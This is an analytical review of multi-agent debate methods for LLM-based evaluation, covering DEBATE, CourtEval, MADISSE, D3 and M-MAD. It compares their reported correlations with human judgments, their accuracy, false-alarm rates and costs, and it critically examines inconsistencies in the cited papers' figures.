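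Another test partly addresses these doubts. Kim and colleagues wrote a longer strict prompt that suggests using incisive questions and counterfactual cases, and lets the Critic approve a score only when "absolutely sure" that it is objective and accurate. The correlation was 0.601, compared with 0.597 for the short version. The result does not depend on the exact phrasing or on the short prompt's lack of permission to approve a score. But both prompts tell the Critic to object as much as possible, so this is evidence of robustness only among harsh prompts.

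Judging by the published score distributions, DEBATE's harsh Critic did not drag scores down on average. DEBATE's mean works out at 3.44 for coherence, against 3.41 for the human raters, and at 4.60 for fluency, against 4.69. However, DEBATE gave the lowest fluency score, 1, to 7.7% of summaries (roughly 123), while people gave it to 0.6% (roughly 10). The paper gives no distribution of the Scorer's first scores, so these 1s could be good scores that the Critic talked down or bad first scores that it failed to correct. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) tests more directly how strict and lenient roles shift a panel's scores.

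### CourtEval adds a defender

CourtEval keeps this structure and borrows its roles from a courtroom. The Grader is the judge, the Critic is the prosecutor, and a new agent, the Defender, is the defense attorney. A Controller passes messages between them, as the Commander does in DEBATE. The Grader gives an initial score before receiving any arguments. The Critic challenges the score, the Defender replies, and the Grader considers both and may revise its score. The cycle can repeat.

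The Critic's prompt closely follows DEBATE's. The Defender's prompt tells it to review the Critic's feedback and "criticize feedback as much as possible", which makes it a second devil's advocate, arguing against the first. It would presumably resist a justified correction as readily as an unfair attack. The prompt also tells the Defender to read "the paper and its summary", although the benchmarks contain news articles and conversations.

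Kumar and colleagues describe the procedure differently in their text and their pseudocode. In the text, the Defender answers the Critic's arguments, and either of them can end the debate. In the pseudocode, the Defender receives only the task and the score, and the debate ends early only if both find no issue.

The two worked examples in CourtEval match the paper's description. Both use summaries of a report that the footballer Jordan Henderson had agreed a new contract with Liverpool. In each, the human score for coherence is 2 and the Grader starts at 3. In one example, the Critic demands a 1. The Defender calls the criticism too harsh, but proposes a 2 instead of defending the 3. The Grader settles on 2, which it finds more balanced because the summary has a basic structure despite its flaws.

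In the other example, the Critic proposes a 2 and the Defender supports the original 3. The Grader sides with the Critic because the summary ends abruptly and leaves out the length of the contract and the salary. Missing facts are a matter of relevance, not coherence. But the coherence template that DEBATE adapted from G-Eval also includes an instruction to check for key points, and CourtEval builds on the same prompts, so the confusion may come from them.

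Kumar and colleagues used the same two benchmarks and ran the competing systems themselves. The average Spearman correlations were:

| Base model | SummEval: G-Eval | SummEval: DEBATE | SummEval: CourtEval | Topical-Chat: G-Eval | Topical-Chat: DEBATE | Topical-Chat: CourtEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 0.290 | 0.424 | 0.446 | 0.322 | 0.444 | 0.454 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.342 | 0.421 | 0.452 | 0.380 | 0.469 | 0.507 |
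| GPT-3.5 | 0.394 | 0.463 | 0.492 | 0.414 | 0.497 | 0.532 |
| GPT-4o | 0.517 | 0.592 | 0.621 | 0.622 | 0.685 | 0.736 |

With GPT-4o, ChatEval reached 0.524 on SummEval and 0.652 on Topical-Chat. Kumar and colleagues attribute its lower results to the agents' tendency to accept a wrong score once another agent has given a convincing reason for it.

These figures need independent replication, because some are oddly regular. With Gemini Pro on Topical-Chat, CourtEval beats DEBATE by exactly 0.010 on all four dimensions and both correlation measures. The GPT-4o results for DEBATE on SummEval are 0.004 or 0.005 below those Kim and colleagues published for GPT-4, on every dimension and both measures. Differences between separately computed correlations would normally vary more than this, and the paper does not comment on it. Nine of the ten numbers in the G-Eval row for GPT-3.5 on SummEval also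 match the row that Kim and colleagues print for a different metric, GPTScore, so the labels may be wrong.

No experiment tests CourtEval without the Defender. The nearest substitute is the comparison with DEBATE, which has no such role. At face value, it suggests a gain of 0.02 to 0.03 on SummEval, but the other agents' prompts also differ, and CourtEval makes an extra model call in each round. Kumar and colleagues also found that the Defender does not reliably prevent harsh scores. CourtEval still gave fluency scores of 2 or 3 to summaries that had small capitalisation or punctuation errors but that people rated 4 or 5. DEBATE's Critic dismissed errors of this kind in the Merson example.

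In a test on 30% of SummEval, CourtEval improved for up to four rounds, then fluctuated without improving further. Four rounds take about 12 times as long as a single judge. Kumar and colleagues estimate a cost of $0.0377 per text and dimension, or about $240 for all of SummEval. That estimate assumes GPT-4o prices half as high as those they quote elsewhere in the paper.

### Does a judge need an opponent?

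The argument for assigning a critic is that a judge working alone tends to stand by its first impression. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, using questions about the latitudes of cities. A model chose one of two answers, then received advice supposedly from another model and answered again. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when it could not see its first choice, but in only 13.1% when it could. When it could see its first choice, it changed its answer only if the advice opposed that choice.

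DEBATE's Scorer also sees its earlier score, which may be why the neutral critic, which could simply agree, achieved so little. In the same experiment, though, the model overreacted to opposing advice when its first answer was hidden, lowering its confidence about 2.6 times as much as the adviser's stated accuracy warranted. When the answer was visible, this overreaction partly offset the model's tendency to stick with it, and the model remained slightly too confident in its first choice.

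The main objection is that a critic told to object will also object to sound scores. Motger and colleagues note that assigned stances can impose conflict that the task does not call for. This problem also affects systems that give agents a verdict to defend before the debate begins. The harm depends on how easily the judge gives in. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) gave eight models a fully argued rebuttal of their answers to multiple-choice questions. On average, the models accepted the rebuttal in 66.4% of cases when their first answer was wrong, but also in 45.2% when it was right.

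These rates give a rough idea of when constant objection pays. Suppose a judge's first verdict is right with probability p, and a critic always argues for another answer, which is the correct one whenever the judge was wrong. The judge's accuracy after the debate is then

p × (1 − 0.452) + (1 − p) × 0.664

A judge that starts at 40% accuracy rises to 62%, while one that starts at 80% falls to 57%. The break-even point is just under 60%. Scores on a five-point scale differ from multiple-choice answers because a first score is often slightly wrong and a revision can be partly right. Still, the calculation suggests that a relentless critic helps weak judges and harms strong ones, unless the critic can recognise a good score and leave it alone.

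DEBATE's higher correlations suggest that its Critic's useful objections outweighed the harmful ones on these benchmarks, at least for ranking texts. The correlations don't show how often the Critic made a good score worse, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they did not analyse the agents' arguments quantitatively. With a stronger base model, more of the first scores would presumably be right, and the same prompt could do more harm than good.

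One way to limit the damage is to change who decides. When Kim and Khashabi showed models both answers side by side, instead of presenting one as a challenge to the model's own, the models abandoned right answers less often, in about 31% of cases. They also corrected fewer wrong ones, about 56%, but the net effect was better. Kim and colleagues tried something similar by adding a tie-breaker, a fourth agent that reads the whole exchange and sets the score if the Scorer and Critic still disagree at the end. The tie-breaker improved the panel with the neutral critic, though not to DEBATE's level. Combining it with the devil's advocate gave the best results.

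## MADISSE and D3: debaters told which side to take

MADISSE and D3 assign each agent a side before any agent has judged the text, regardless of what that agent would have concluded alone. In DEBATE, by contrast, the Critic responds to a score that another agent has already given. MADISSE checks whether a summary is faithful to its source, and gives half of its agents the initial opinion that the summary is faithful and the other half the opinion that it is not. D3 compares two answers and gives each one an advocate.

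### How MADISSE assigns stances

Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?*, observe that a single model acting as judge misses many errors in fluent summaries. If the prompt states that a summary is unfaithful, however, the same model can find valid objections it would otherwise miss. MADISSE uses this effect by giving debaters an opinion about the summary before they begin.

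Four agents share one base model, Llama 3 70B in the main experiments. Each receives the document, the summary, 13 guidelines and a chat history. Before the first round, that history consists of four lines that no agent wrote, in which two agents call the summary faithful and two call it unfaithful. Agent 1, for example, reads that it has called the summary faithful and that Agent 2 has called it unfaithful.

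Koupaee and colleagues describe the agents as forced to justify the assigned belief, but their published prompt only asks each agent to determine whether the summary is consistent with the document. An agent can therefore abandon its planted opinion in its first message, after which the planted lines drop out of the history. Planting an opinion this way is a much weaker intervention than DEBATE's standing order to object.

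In the following rounds, the agents read each other's arguments in shuffled order, respond to them, and may change their labels. The debate ends when all four agree or after three rounds. If they still disagree, several adjudicators read the final arguments, each in a different random order, and decide by majority vote. A larger version runs three separate debates and combines their results, so that a persuasive mistake in one debate can't spread to the others.

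Koupaee and colleagues derived the guidelines by having agents judge a small set of labelled summaries and list the rules they had applied. The researchers kept the rules behind correct verdicts and negated the rules behind wrong ones. Under one guideline, a summary can leave out crucial details and still be consistent. The single judge's prompt has no guidelines, so the fairer test of the stances is to compare the same debate with and without assigned stances.

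### More errors found, and more false alarms

The tests used 266 summaries each from MeetingBank (meetings) and MediaSum (media interviews), and 558 each from two news collections, CNN and XSum. The main measure is balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on faithful summaries and the accuracy on unfaithful ones. Guessing gives 50%. Plain accuracy would be misleading on CNN, where only 10% of summaries are unfaithful.

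| Evaluator | MeetingBank | MediaSum | CNN | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 68.2% | 56.2% | 60.2% | 68.1% |
| Single judge, majority of several samples | 69.1% | 61.1% | 62.6% | 68.9% |
| Debate without stances | 69.1% | 63.1% | 60.3% | 70.2% |
| MADISSE | 75.1% | 66.6% | 66.9% | 75.1% |
| MADISSE, majority of three debates | 77.4% | 70.6% | 69.0% | 74.7% |

Debate without stances did little better than sampling a single judge several times. Adding the stances raised balanced accuracy by 3.5 to 6.6 points. Converting the published error rates into numbers of summaries shows where this gain comes from:

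| Dataset | Missed errors, no stances | Missed errors, stances | False alarms, no stances | False alarms, stances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeetingBank | 57 of 98 | 26 | 6 of 168 | 42 |
| MediaSum | 84 of 116 | 59 | 2 of 150 | 24 |
| CNN | 45 of 57 | 32 | 5 of 501 | 23 |
| XSum | 136 of 273 | 69 | 28 of 285 | 88 |
| Total | 322 of 544 | 186 | 41 of 1,104 | 177 |

With stances, the panel caught 136 more unfaithful summaries and wrongly flagged 136 more faithful ones. Both panels therefore misjudged 363 of the 1,648 summaries. Balanced accuracy still rises, because there are fewer unfaithful summaries and each one counts for more. The trade may well be worth making in medicine, which Koupaee and colleagues give as an example of a field where a missed error can be critical. It is less attractive for a publisher that has to recheck every flagged summary. (The XSum figures need some caution, because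 the published error rates imply a balanced accuracy of 71.9%, not 75.1%.)

The three-debate version is a clearer improvement. It missed 188 errors, about as many as a single debate with stances, but raised only 140 false alarms, for a total of 328 mistakes. No experiment included three debates without stances, so part of this improvement may come from the extra votes.

Koupaee and colleagues suggest that some false alarms come from superficial objections, such as missing context, and others from ambiguous summaries. The stances may also simply make agents quicker to call a summary unfaithful. An experiment on MediaSum supports this explanation. Using the three-debate version, Koupaee and colleagues changed how many agents started on each side:

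| Starting stances | Missed errors | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 faithful, 2 unfaithful | 44.8% | 14.0% |
| 2 faithful, 3 unfaithful | 37.1% | 23.3% |
| 3 faithful, 2 unfaithful | 71.6% | 4.0% |

Switching one debater's assigned stance in a panel of five nearly doubled the share of missed errors on the same summaries. When most debaters started on the faithful side, the results were close to those of a panel with no assigned stances (72.4% and 1.3%). A single judge told to assume there is an error and look for it might achieve a similar trade-off with much less computation, but the paper doesn't test this.

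The side effects are larger with weaker models. With Llama 3 8B, false alarms on MediaSum rose from 2.7% for the single judge to 37.3% for MADISSE. With GPT-4o mini on CNN, balanced accuracy improved from 58.2% to 70.8%, but Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, fell from 0.22 to 0.13. MiniCheck, a model trained to check facts, beat a single MADISSE debate on CNN (70.0%) and MediaSum (69.5%) without any discussion.

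### Summaries that are both faithful and unfaithful

Both sides of a debate sometimes have a good case. One summary in the paper reports remarks that Angela Merkel made "after US President Donald Trump's comments on climate change and Brexit". The article supports this wording if it means that Merkel spoke after Brexit and after Trump's comments on climate change, but not if it means that Trump commented on both subjects.

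Koupaee and colleagues call a summary ambiguous if it has several correct interpretations that lead to different verdicts on faithfulness. They distinguish 16 types of ambiguity in three main groups. Summaries in the first group contain an inference that a reader can't trace directly to the source, such as "some streets will be closed" when the source only announces a street festival. Those in the second have wording with several meanings, like the Merkel example. Those in the third take information out of context or merge separate points.

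Professional linguists applied this scheme to 770 sentences from MeetingBank summaries, and 131 of them (17%) were labeled ambiguous. The linguists' initial agreement was modest, with a kappa of about 0.40, and reached about 0.73 only after two experts reviewed the annotations.

That 17% depends heavily on how "ambiguous" is defined. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) annotated 2,044 summary sentences and called a sentence ambiguous only if different readings of it led to different labels. Fewer than 1% qualified. They put another 9% in a separate category for claims that are correct but need outside knowledge. For example, a summary may state that Jack Nicklaus won the Masters golf tournament six times when the article mentions only green jackets, which the tournament's winners receive. The models they tested, including GPT-5, recognised few of the sentences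 in either category, and mostly labelled those that need outside knowledge as faithful.

Koupaee and colleagues also tried to detect ambiguity automatically. They first asked a single judge about each sentence 41 times and counted the sentence as ambiguous if the answers split nearly evenly. Balanced accuracy was 52.0%, barely above chance. Giving a model the list of ambiguity types raised it to 59.3%. Accuracy reached 66.1% when they counted a sentence as ambiguous if no MADISSE agent had given up its assigned stance after three rounds. The best method, at 71.4%, gave a model the list and the debate arguments and asked it whether each side had a sound case.

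These results are the best evidence that MADISSE's debates produce useful information beyond the final verdict. They also suggest reporting ambiguity as a separate result. For summaries of stories, where ambiguity is often intentional, *Is the Top Still Spinning?* (2025) goes further and proposes that a model rewrite ambiguous claims, so that the evaluation measures how far the original was from a plainly faithful version.

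### D3's advocates, judge and jury

*Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)* (Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi, 2024) assigns sides more strictly. Each advocate must defend its answer to the end, however weak the answer is. The prompt for one version describes a "fierce advocate" and encourages rhetoric and persuasion.

D3 has two forms. In Multi-Advocate One-Round Evaluation (MORE), three advocates for each answer write their arguments in parallel. The system merges each team's arguments into one defense, and a judge scores the two defenses once. In Single-Advocate Multi-Round Evaluation (SAMRE), each answer has one advocate, which revises its case after every round using the judge's feedback and the opponent's last argument.

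The judge's scores guide the debate, but a jury decides the result. Five jurors read the anonymised transcript and vote independently. Each has a written persona: a retired ethics professor, a young environmental activist, a business owner, a social worker or a technology entrepreneur. The judge's total score breaks ties.

To limit costs, SAMRE stops once the gap between the two answers' scores stabilises or the debate reaches a limit on rounds or tokens (the word fragments that providers charge for). With a maximum of five rounds, 58% of debates ended by the second round. Harrasse and colleagues report that stopping early used 40% fewer tokens than always running five rounds, and that continuing after the scores stabilised changed only 6% of verdicts.

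The judge rates the arguments as well as the answers. Its criteria include clarity of expression and success in addressing the opponent's points, so a skilful defense can earn a poor answer a high score. In SAMRE, the judge is also told to give feedback that will make the two scores diverge, so a growing gap may reflect that instruction more than a real difference in quality.

Harrasse and colleagues offer a mathematical argument that several advocates separate good answers from bad ones better than one advocate can. They assume that arguments for the better answer tend to score higher, then compare the best of k arguments on each side. The conclusion does not follow in general. Suppose an argument scores either 1 or 0, and that an advocate for the better answer scores 1 with probability 0.9, against 0.6 for the worse answer. With one advocate each, the expected gap is 0.3. With three, it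 is

(1 − 0.1³) − (1 − 0.4³) = 0.999 − 0.936 = 0.063

The extra advocates mostly help the worse answer, because a single advocate is already likely to find a good argument for the better one. If good arguments are rarer, and each advocate finds one with probability 0.3 for the better answer and 0.1 for the worse, three advocates per answer widen the gap from 0.2 to 0.386. Additional advocates therefore help when strong arguments are hard to find, and hurt when almost any answer can be made to sound good.

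### D3's reported accuracy and cost

The main experiments used GPT-4 Turbo for every role and compared the verdicts with the preferences recorded in three benchmarks. The last two columns are averages per evaluation on MT-Bench.

| Evaluator | MT-Bench | AlignBench | AUTO-J | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 72.5% | 68.0% | 70.3% | 850 | $0.09 |
| ChatEval | 78.2% | 75.1% | 76.5% | 2,800 | $0.28 |
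| D3, MORE | 85.1% | 82.3% | 83.9% | 3,050 | $0.31 |
| D3, SAMRE | 86.3% | 83.5% | 85.2% | 4,650 | $0.47 |

If the reported results are accurate, MORE gives more improvement per token than SAMRE. MORE scores 12.6 points higher than the single judge on MT-Bench and uses about 3.6 times as many tokens. SAMRE scores another 1.2 points higher but uses about 50% more tokens than MORE.

It is much less clear that the advocates are responsible. Harrasse and colleagues varied the jury and measured accuracies of 72.5% with one juror and no persona, 81.3% with five jurors and no personas, and 85.1% with five personas. The single judge also scored 72.5%. If the lone juror read the advocates' arguments, those arguments made no difference to its accuracy. If it did not, the rise to 81.3% combines the effect of the advocates with that of four extra votes. Testing a jury that votes without hearing any advocates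 would settle the question, but the paper does not include that test.

The results also depend on the base model. On 100 MT-Bench questions with Llama 3 70B, the single judge reached 68.3%, ChatEval 73.1% and MORE 73.9%. Using advocates and a jury added 0.8 points over ChatEval's ordinary discussion, compared with 6.9 points with GPT-4 Turbo.

MORE's accuracy on MT-Bench is given as 85.1% overall, but 80.6% for objective tasks and 80.9% for subjective ones. An overall accuracy can't be higher than both of its parts, so the breakdown by task must omit many easier questions or come from a different test. Harrasse and colleagues describe AUTO-J as using GPT-4's judgments. If it does, agreement on that benchmark may not be agreement with people.

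### Assigned and spontaneous disagreement

Assigning stances ensures that someone raises a side that might otherwise go unexamined, but it also makes the initial disagreement uninformative. If independent judges split two against two, the text is probably harder to judge than one they all agree on. MADISSE's agents start with a two-two split on every summary, good or bad, so this split isn't evidence that the summary is hard to judge. A measure of panel diversity that counted these assigned stances would give the same value for every summary.

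The side a debater ends up on is informative only if the debater was free to change sides. Persistent disagreement in MADISSE had some value for detecting ambiguity because its debaters could do so. D3's advocates can't, so all the useful information has to come from their arguments and the jury's ability to assess them.

Assigned stances help most when an error is easy to overlook but easy to verify, like a wrong date in a fluent summary. An agent that starts from the stance "unfaithful" has a reason to look for the error, and the others can check its objection against the source. MADISSE missed fewer errors, which fits this account, but its false alarms show that agents also accept objections that human annotators would reject.

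The danger is an eloquent case for the wrong side. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, studied this on a task that resembles MADISSE's. Two models argued over whether a response by GPT-4 contained an error, and a judge decided. In the competitive version, each debater defended an assigned answer and tried to win. The main measure was F2, which combines precision P (the share of flagged responses that contain errors) with recall R (the share of errors found), and gives recall more weight:

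F2 = 5PR / (4P + R)

In ten runs with each of four model arrangements, competitive debate scored 10 to 38 points below the better of its two debaters working alone. It also found fewer errors, the opposite of MADISSE's result. The transcripts contained invented evidence and overconfident claims, such as calling a response "fundamentally flawed". MADISSE's agents can drop a bad case after one message, which may explain much of the difference.

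Chen and colleagues relate this to the cheap talk problem in game theory. If debaters gain only from winning and face no penalty for what they claim, their messages may carry no information about the truth. An ideal judge would then ignore the debate and do no worse than before, but a real judge can be misled. This worst case need not occur. Chen and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which models argued more persuasively for correct answers, and competitive debate did help the judge.

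Collaborative debate, the proposed alternative to competitive debate, starts only when the two models' initial answers differ. The debaters still defend opposite answers, but the prompt asks them to quote checkable evidence, accept valid points from the other side, and name a weakness in their own argument. With two models of similar ability, this scored 2.1 to 2.6 points above the better model alone. Competitive debate also improved when restricted to cases of disagreement, but it still scored lower than collaborative debate. Part of the harm from competitive debate therefore comes from arguing over cases where the models already agree, and part from the instruction to win.

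The evidence that competitive debate fails is stronger than the evidence that collaborative debate helps. About 62% of GPT-4's responses contain an error, so a detector that flagged every response would have an F2 of about 89. No debate system in the paper averaged more than 86.3 on these responses. A two-point gain in F2 may therefore show only that the panel flags more responses. But competitive debate also did worse on F1, which weights precision and recall equally. In one pairing it scored 60.1, while GPT-4o mini alone scored 74.9.

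Relying on spontaneous disagreement only works if the agents start with different views. When Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o mini for both debaters and the judge, even collaborative debate scored slightly below the single model, at 80.9 against 82.2. Koupaee and colleagues' 41 repeated judgments suggest the same problem, since disagreement among one model's judgments revealed almost nothing about which sentences were ambiguous.

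## M-MAD: debate within fixed quality dimensions

The agents in M-MAD (Multidimensional Multi-Agent Debate) differ in the kind of error they look for, whereas ChatEval's differ in character and MADISSE's in the side they start on. Feng, Su and colleagues (2024) designed M-MAD to evaluate machine translation and presented it in 2025 at ACL, a computational-linguistics conference. Its quality dimensions come from Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a scheme the translation industry uses to record and weigh errors.

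### How MQM turns errors into a score

An MQM annotator doesn't give a translation an overall mark. Instead, the annotator highlights each error and labels it with a category and a severity, and a formula adds up the penalties. Two EU research projects developed MQM between 2012 and 2018 as a general framework that users can adapt. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, adapted it for research on machine translation, with these penalties:

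| Severity | Meaning | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Major | An actual error of translation or grammar | 5 (25 if the whole passage is garbled) |
| Minor | A smaller imperfection | 1 (0.1 for punctuation) |
| Neutral | A purely subjective opinion | 0 |

*HiMATE* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a Chinese sentence means "I hope you can find out about it", but the translation reads "I hope you know about it". The human annotator marked "know about it" as a major mistranslation and found no other error, so the penalty is 5. Researchers usually write this as −5 so that higher scores are better. If the annotator had also marked a clumsy but harmless phrase, the score would have been −6.

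The weights are partly conventional. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it gave stable rankings of translation systems while still separating good systems from bad. They also dropped the "critical" severity found in many versions of MQM because its definition often depends on context. *LQM* (2026), a redesign that sorts errors by linguistic level, includes critical errors, with a weight of 25.

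### Splitting, debating and merging

M-MAD uses four MQM dimensions. Accuracy covers added, missing, mistranslated and untranslated content. Fluency covers grammar, spelling, punctuation and similar problems. Terminology covers terms that are inconsistent or wrong for the context, and style covers awkward wording.

In the first stage, one agent per dimension receives the source text, the translation, definitions of that dimension's error types and four worked examples. The agent lists each error it finds, with the exact words, type and severity.

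In the second stage, two debaters discuss each dimension in which the first agent found an error. One starts from the original list of errors, and the other from a copy in which every major error is relabeled as minor. As in MADISSE, an assigned opinion creates the disagreement, and either debater may change its position. After each round, another model call checks whether the two lists agree. If they still differ after the last round, the side that supports the original list wins.

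In the third stage, a final judge merges the four lists. When several errors cover the same words, it keeps only the most severe, as the instructions for human annotators also require. Each major error then subtracts 5 from the score, and each minor error subtracts 1. M-MAD leaves out the reduced penalty for punctuation used in the human scores, so a misplaced comma can lower the score ten times as much.

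The debate favours lower severities. The second debater can start with milder ratings than the first but not harsher ones, and both are prompted to lean towards "minor" in doubtful cases. If the first agent has already labelled every error minor, the debaters start from identical lists and have nothing to dispute. In Zhang and colleagues' example of this, M-MAD's first agent labelled "know about it" a minor omission, for a score of −1 instead of −5, and the later stages left that unchanged.

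### A watch advertisement

The debate is more useful when the first agents are too harsh. Feng and colleagues illustrate this with a translated watch advertisement, which a human annotator scored −4 for four minor style errors. They compare M-MAD with two single judges that use one prompt for all kinds of error. GEMBA-MQM scored the translation −10, and EAPrompt, from *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023), scored it −13.

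M-MAD's first stage was even harsher, listing three major and three minor errors, which would give a score of −18. The debaters reduced every major error to minor, raising the score to −6, and the final judge removed two overlapping entries, raising it to −4.

M-MAD's final score matches the human one, but the lists of errors differ. All four human marks concern awkward wording, while two of M-MAD's four concern the omission of the closing remark that the watch suits the buyer and makes an impressive gift. That remark is in the Chinese text, so M-MAD found a real error that the annotator had not marked, and the debate then made it count for less. A reader who saw only the two scores would think the evaluator and the annotator agreed completely, but MQM also lists the errors behind each score, so the disagreement is easy to find.

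### Comparison with single judges and trained metrics

Feng and colleagues ran M-MAD and both single judges on GPT-4o mini. The test data comprised 68,130 translations from Chinese to English, English to German and Hebrew to English, taken from the 2023 metrics task at WMT, an annual machine-translation conference. Human annotators had rated only part of this material, including 1,177 of the 1,976 Chinese passages (Freitag, Mathur and colleagues, 2023, *Results of WMT23 Metrics Shared Task*).

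The main result is a score that averages four measures. For whole translation systems, one measures how often the evaluator ranks a pair of systems in the same order as people do, and another how closely its average scores correlate with theirs. The other two make similar comparisons for individual passages. Judging by the published figures, the correlations are rescaled to run from 0 to 1 before averaging, so an evaluator with no information would score around 0.5.

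The table compares M-MAD with the single judges and with learned metrics, which are models trained on human ratings. The combined score covers Chinese–English and English–German.

| Evaluator | Needs a reference translation | Combined score | Pairs of systems ordered correctly, Chinese–English | Correlation on single passages, Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAPrompt (single judge) | No | 0.772 | 87.6% | 0.516 |
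| GEMBA-MQM (single judge) | No | 0.784 | 93.3% | 0.475 |
| M-MAD | No | 0.814 | 93.3% | 0.577 |
| MetricX-23-QE (learned) | No | 0.806 | 86.7% | 0.647 |
| XCOMET-QE-Ensemble (learned) | No | 0.818 | 88.6% | 0.647 |
| XCOMET-Ensemble (learned) | Yes | 0.826 | 90.5% | 0.650 |

M-MAD and GEMBA-MQM rank translation systems equally well, so M-MAD's advantage comes almost entirely from scoring individual passages. The best learned metrics still score passages better than M-MAD does, but they are worse at ranking systems. M-MAD is therefore a reasonable choice for comparing translation systems when no trained metric is available, but a weaker one for deciding whether a particular sentence needs correction.

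On Hebrew–English, M-MAD scored 0.787, lower than four learned metrics in the paper's table, led by MetricX-23 at 0.807. Feng and colleagues nevertheless describe M-MAD as superior to all other metrics on this language pair.

Using a better base model can achieve much the same result as M-MAD's design. In the official 2023 ranking, GEMBA-MQM with GPT-4 scored 0.802 over the three language pairs. M-MAD with GPT-4o mini averages about 0.805 over the same pairs, although the official score weights its measures somewhat differently. M-MAD also needs many more model calls. With up to three rounds of debate in each dimension, one translation can take 41 calls: four for the first stage, 36 for the debates and one for the final judge. Feng and colleagues write that they could not afford to test it on stronger models such as GPT-4o.

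### The split contributes more than the debate

To find out where the improvement comes from, Feng and colleagues removed one stage at a time and repeated the Chinese–English test:

| Version | Combined score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Full M-MAD | 0.808 | |
| No split into dimensions | 0.767 | −0.041 |
| No debate | 0.802 | −0.006 |
| No final judge | 0.797 | −0.011 |

Removing the split into quality dimensions lowers M-MAD's score about seven times as much as removing the debate. Without the split, M-MAD does worse than GEMBA-MQM, which scored 0.784 on this language pair with a single prompt.

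Debate's contribution is tiny. Most of the 0.006 gain comes from ordering pairs of translation systems, where accuracy rises from 91.4% to 93.3%. The comparison covers 15 systems, which form 105 pairs, so debate corrected a net two pairs. It made almost no difference on individual passages.

Even this gain depends on the form of the debate. Feng and colleagues tried three other formats, in which a judge decides the outcome or a reviewer questions the debaters. These formats scored 0.805, 0.798 and 0.790, so two of the three were worse than no debate. The topic mattered more than the format, since the score fell to 0.666 when the debaters discussed an error's category instead of its severity, and to 0.737 when they had no set topic. The formula doesn't use the category, so the debaters must have changed which errors they listed or how severe they rated them. Existing debate methods, applied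 directly to GEMBA-MQM's output, lowered its score from 0.784 to between 0.665 and 0.728.

Feng and colleagues compared these variants on the same Chinese–English data they used for the main result. Choosing the best of several formats, topics and numbers of rounds on the test data tends to exaggerate the chosen variant's advantage, and an advantage of 0.006 could easily disappear on new data.

The evidence for the split is stronger, but the paper doesn't specify what prompt replaced the four specialised ones. If it was GEMBA-MQM's, removing the split also removed the definitions of error types and most of the worked examples. Zhang and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison using HiMATE, which gives each of 19 error types its own agent. Their single judge looks for the same types in one prompt. Splitting the work raised the Spearman correlation with human scores for all three base models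 and both language pairs they tested. With GPT-4o mini on Chinese–English, the correlation rose from 0.417 to 0.468.

The specialists also reported too many errors. In the same test, the average distance from the human score rose from 0.043 to 0.161 on a normalised scale. Having each agent check its own findings reduced the distance to 0.118, and discussion between agents then reduced it to 0.042 and raised the correlation to 0.502. Discussion may therefore have a clearer purpose after a very fine split, because there are more false errors to remove.

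Newer models may gain less from splitting evaluation by error type. In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler version with GPT-5.4 on English–Russian translations annotated by professional linguists. One call looked for errors of meaning and another for all other errors, with no debate. The two lists together contained slightly more of the annotated errors than a single call found (54.8% against 51.5%), but precision fell from 46.2% to 37.6% and F1 from 48.7 to 44.6. Having a model merge the lists raised F1 only to 45.5. The joined lists were somewhat better than the single call at identifying the better of two translations. Merging the output of three different base models gave a higher F1, 52.1, than either the single call or the split.

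### A shared definition, but limited agreement

Fixed dimensions give the agents a common definition of an error. If an accuracy agent reports an omission, a debater or a human reader can check whether the content is missing. There is no comparable way to check a judgment from a persona such as ChatEval's Critic, who cares about fluent writing.

People who share a definition may still apply it differently. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) compared independent human annotations of the WMT 2023 translations. The F1 between annotators was only 0.51, even when an overlap of one character counted as marking the same error. When the category also had to match, F1 was 0.37 for mistranslation, 0.19 for awkward wording and 0.07 for terms inappropriate to the context. Style and terminology, two of M-MAD's four dimensions, therefore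 depend largely on distinctions that trained annotators rarely agree on. *Multi-Dimensional Machine Translation Evaluation* (2024) found a similar pattern in Korean data, where raters' scores correlated at 0.57 for fluency and 0.54 for accuracy but only 0.34 for style.

The human scores can also be clearly wrong. Feng and colleagues report a case in which an annotator marked ordinary pronouns such as "you" and "her" as major errors, and the translation ended up with a score of −56. M-MAD's score of −2 was more accurate, even though it disagreed with the human score.

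### Reuse within translation and beyond it

MQM's dimensions assume a source text and a translation that should carry over all of its content. A good summary leaves out most of its source, so the accuracy agent would mark omission errors in every summary under its current definition. An answer to an open question has no source text. To use M-MAD for another task, a designer therefore has to replace the dimensions, the definitions, the worked examples and probably the weights, or obtain dimensions from documents about the new task, as *Multi-Agent-as-Judge* (2026) proposes.

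Even within translation, one list of errors doesn't suit every language. *Data-driven Asian Adapted MQM Typology and Automation in Translation Quality Workflows* (Silva, Buchicchio and colleagues, 2024) proposes a separate typology for Asian languages because the usual ones were designed with European languages in mind.

For translation, M-MAD is much easier to reproduce than a panel of improvised personas because it starts from a professional standard. The standard's definitions predate the system, and the human ratings and scoring software are public, so another team can test M-MAD without guessing what its designers meant by accuracy.

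Zhang and colleagues did so, using three base models on translations from WMT's 2022 data. M-MAD came closer than GEMBA-MQM to the human scores in all six combinations of model and language pair, but had a lower Spearman correlation in five of them. A preference for minor errors could explain this pattern, since lenient scores are close to the human ones when most translations are good but make differences between translations harder to see. The test suggests that M-MAD's advantage over a single judge depends on the data, but it doesn't overturn the original result, because Zhang and colleagues were promoting a rival system and used the output of only one translation system per language pair.

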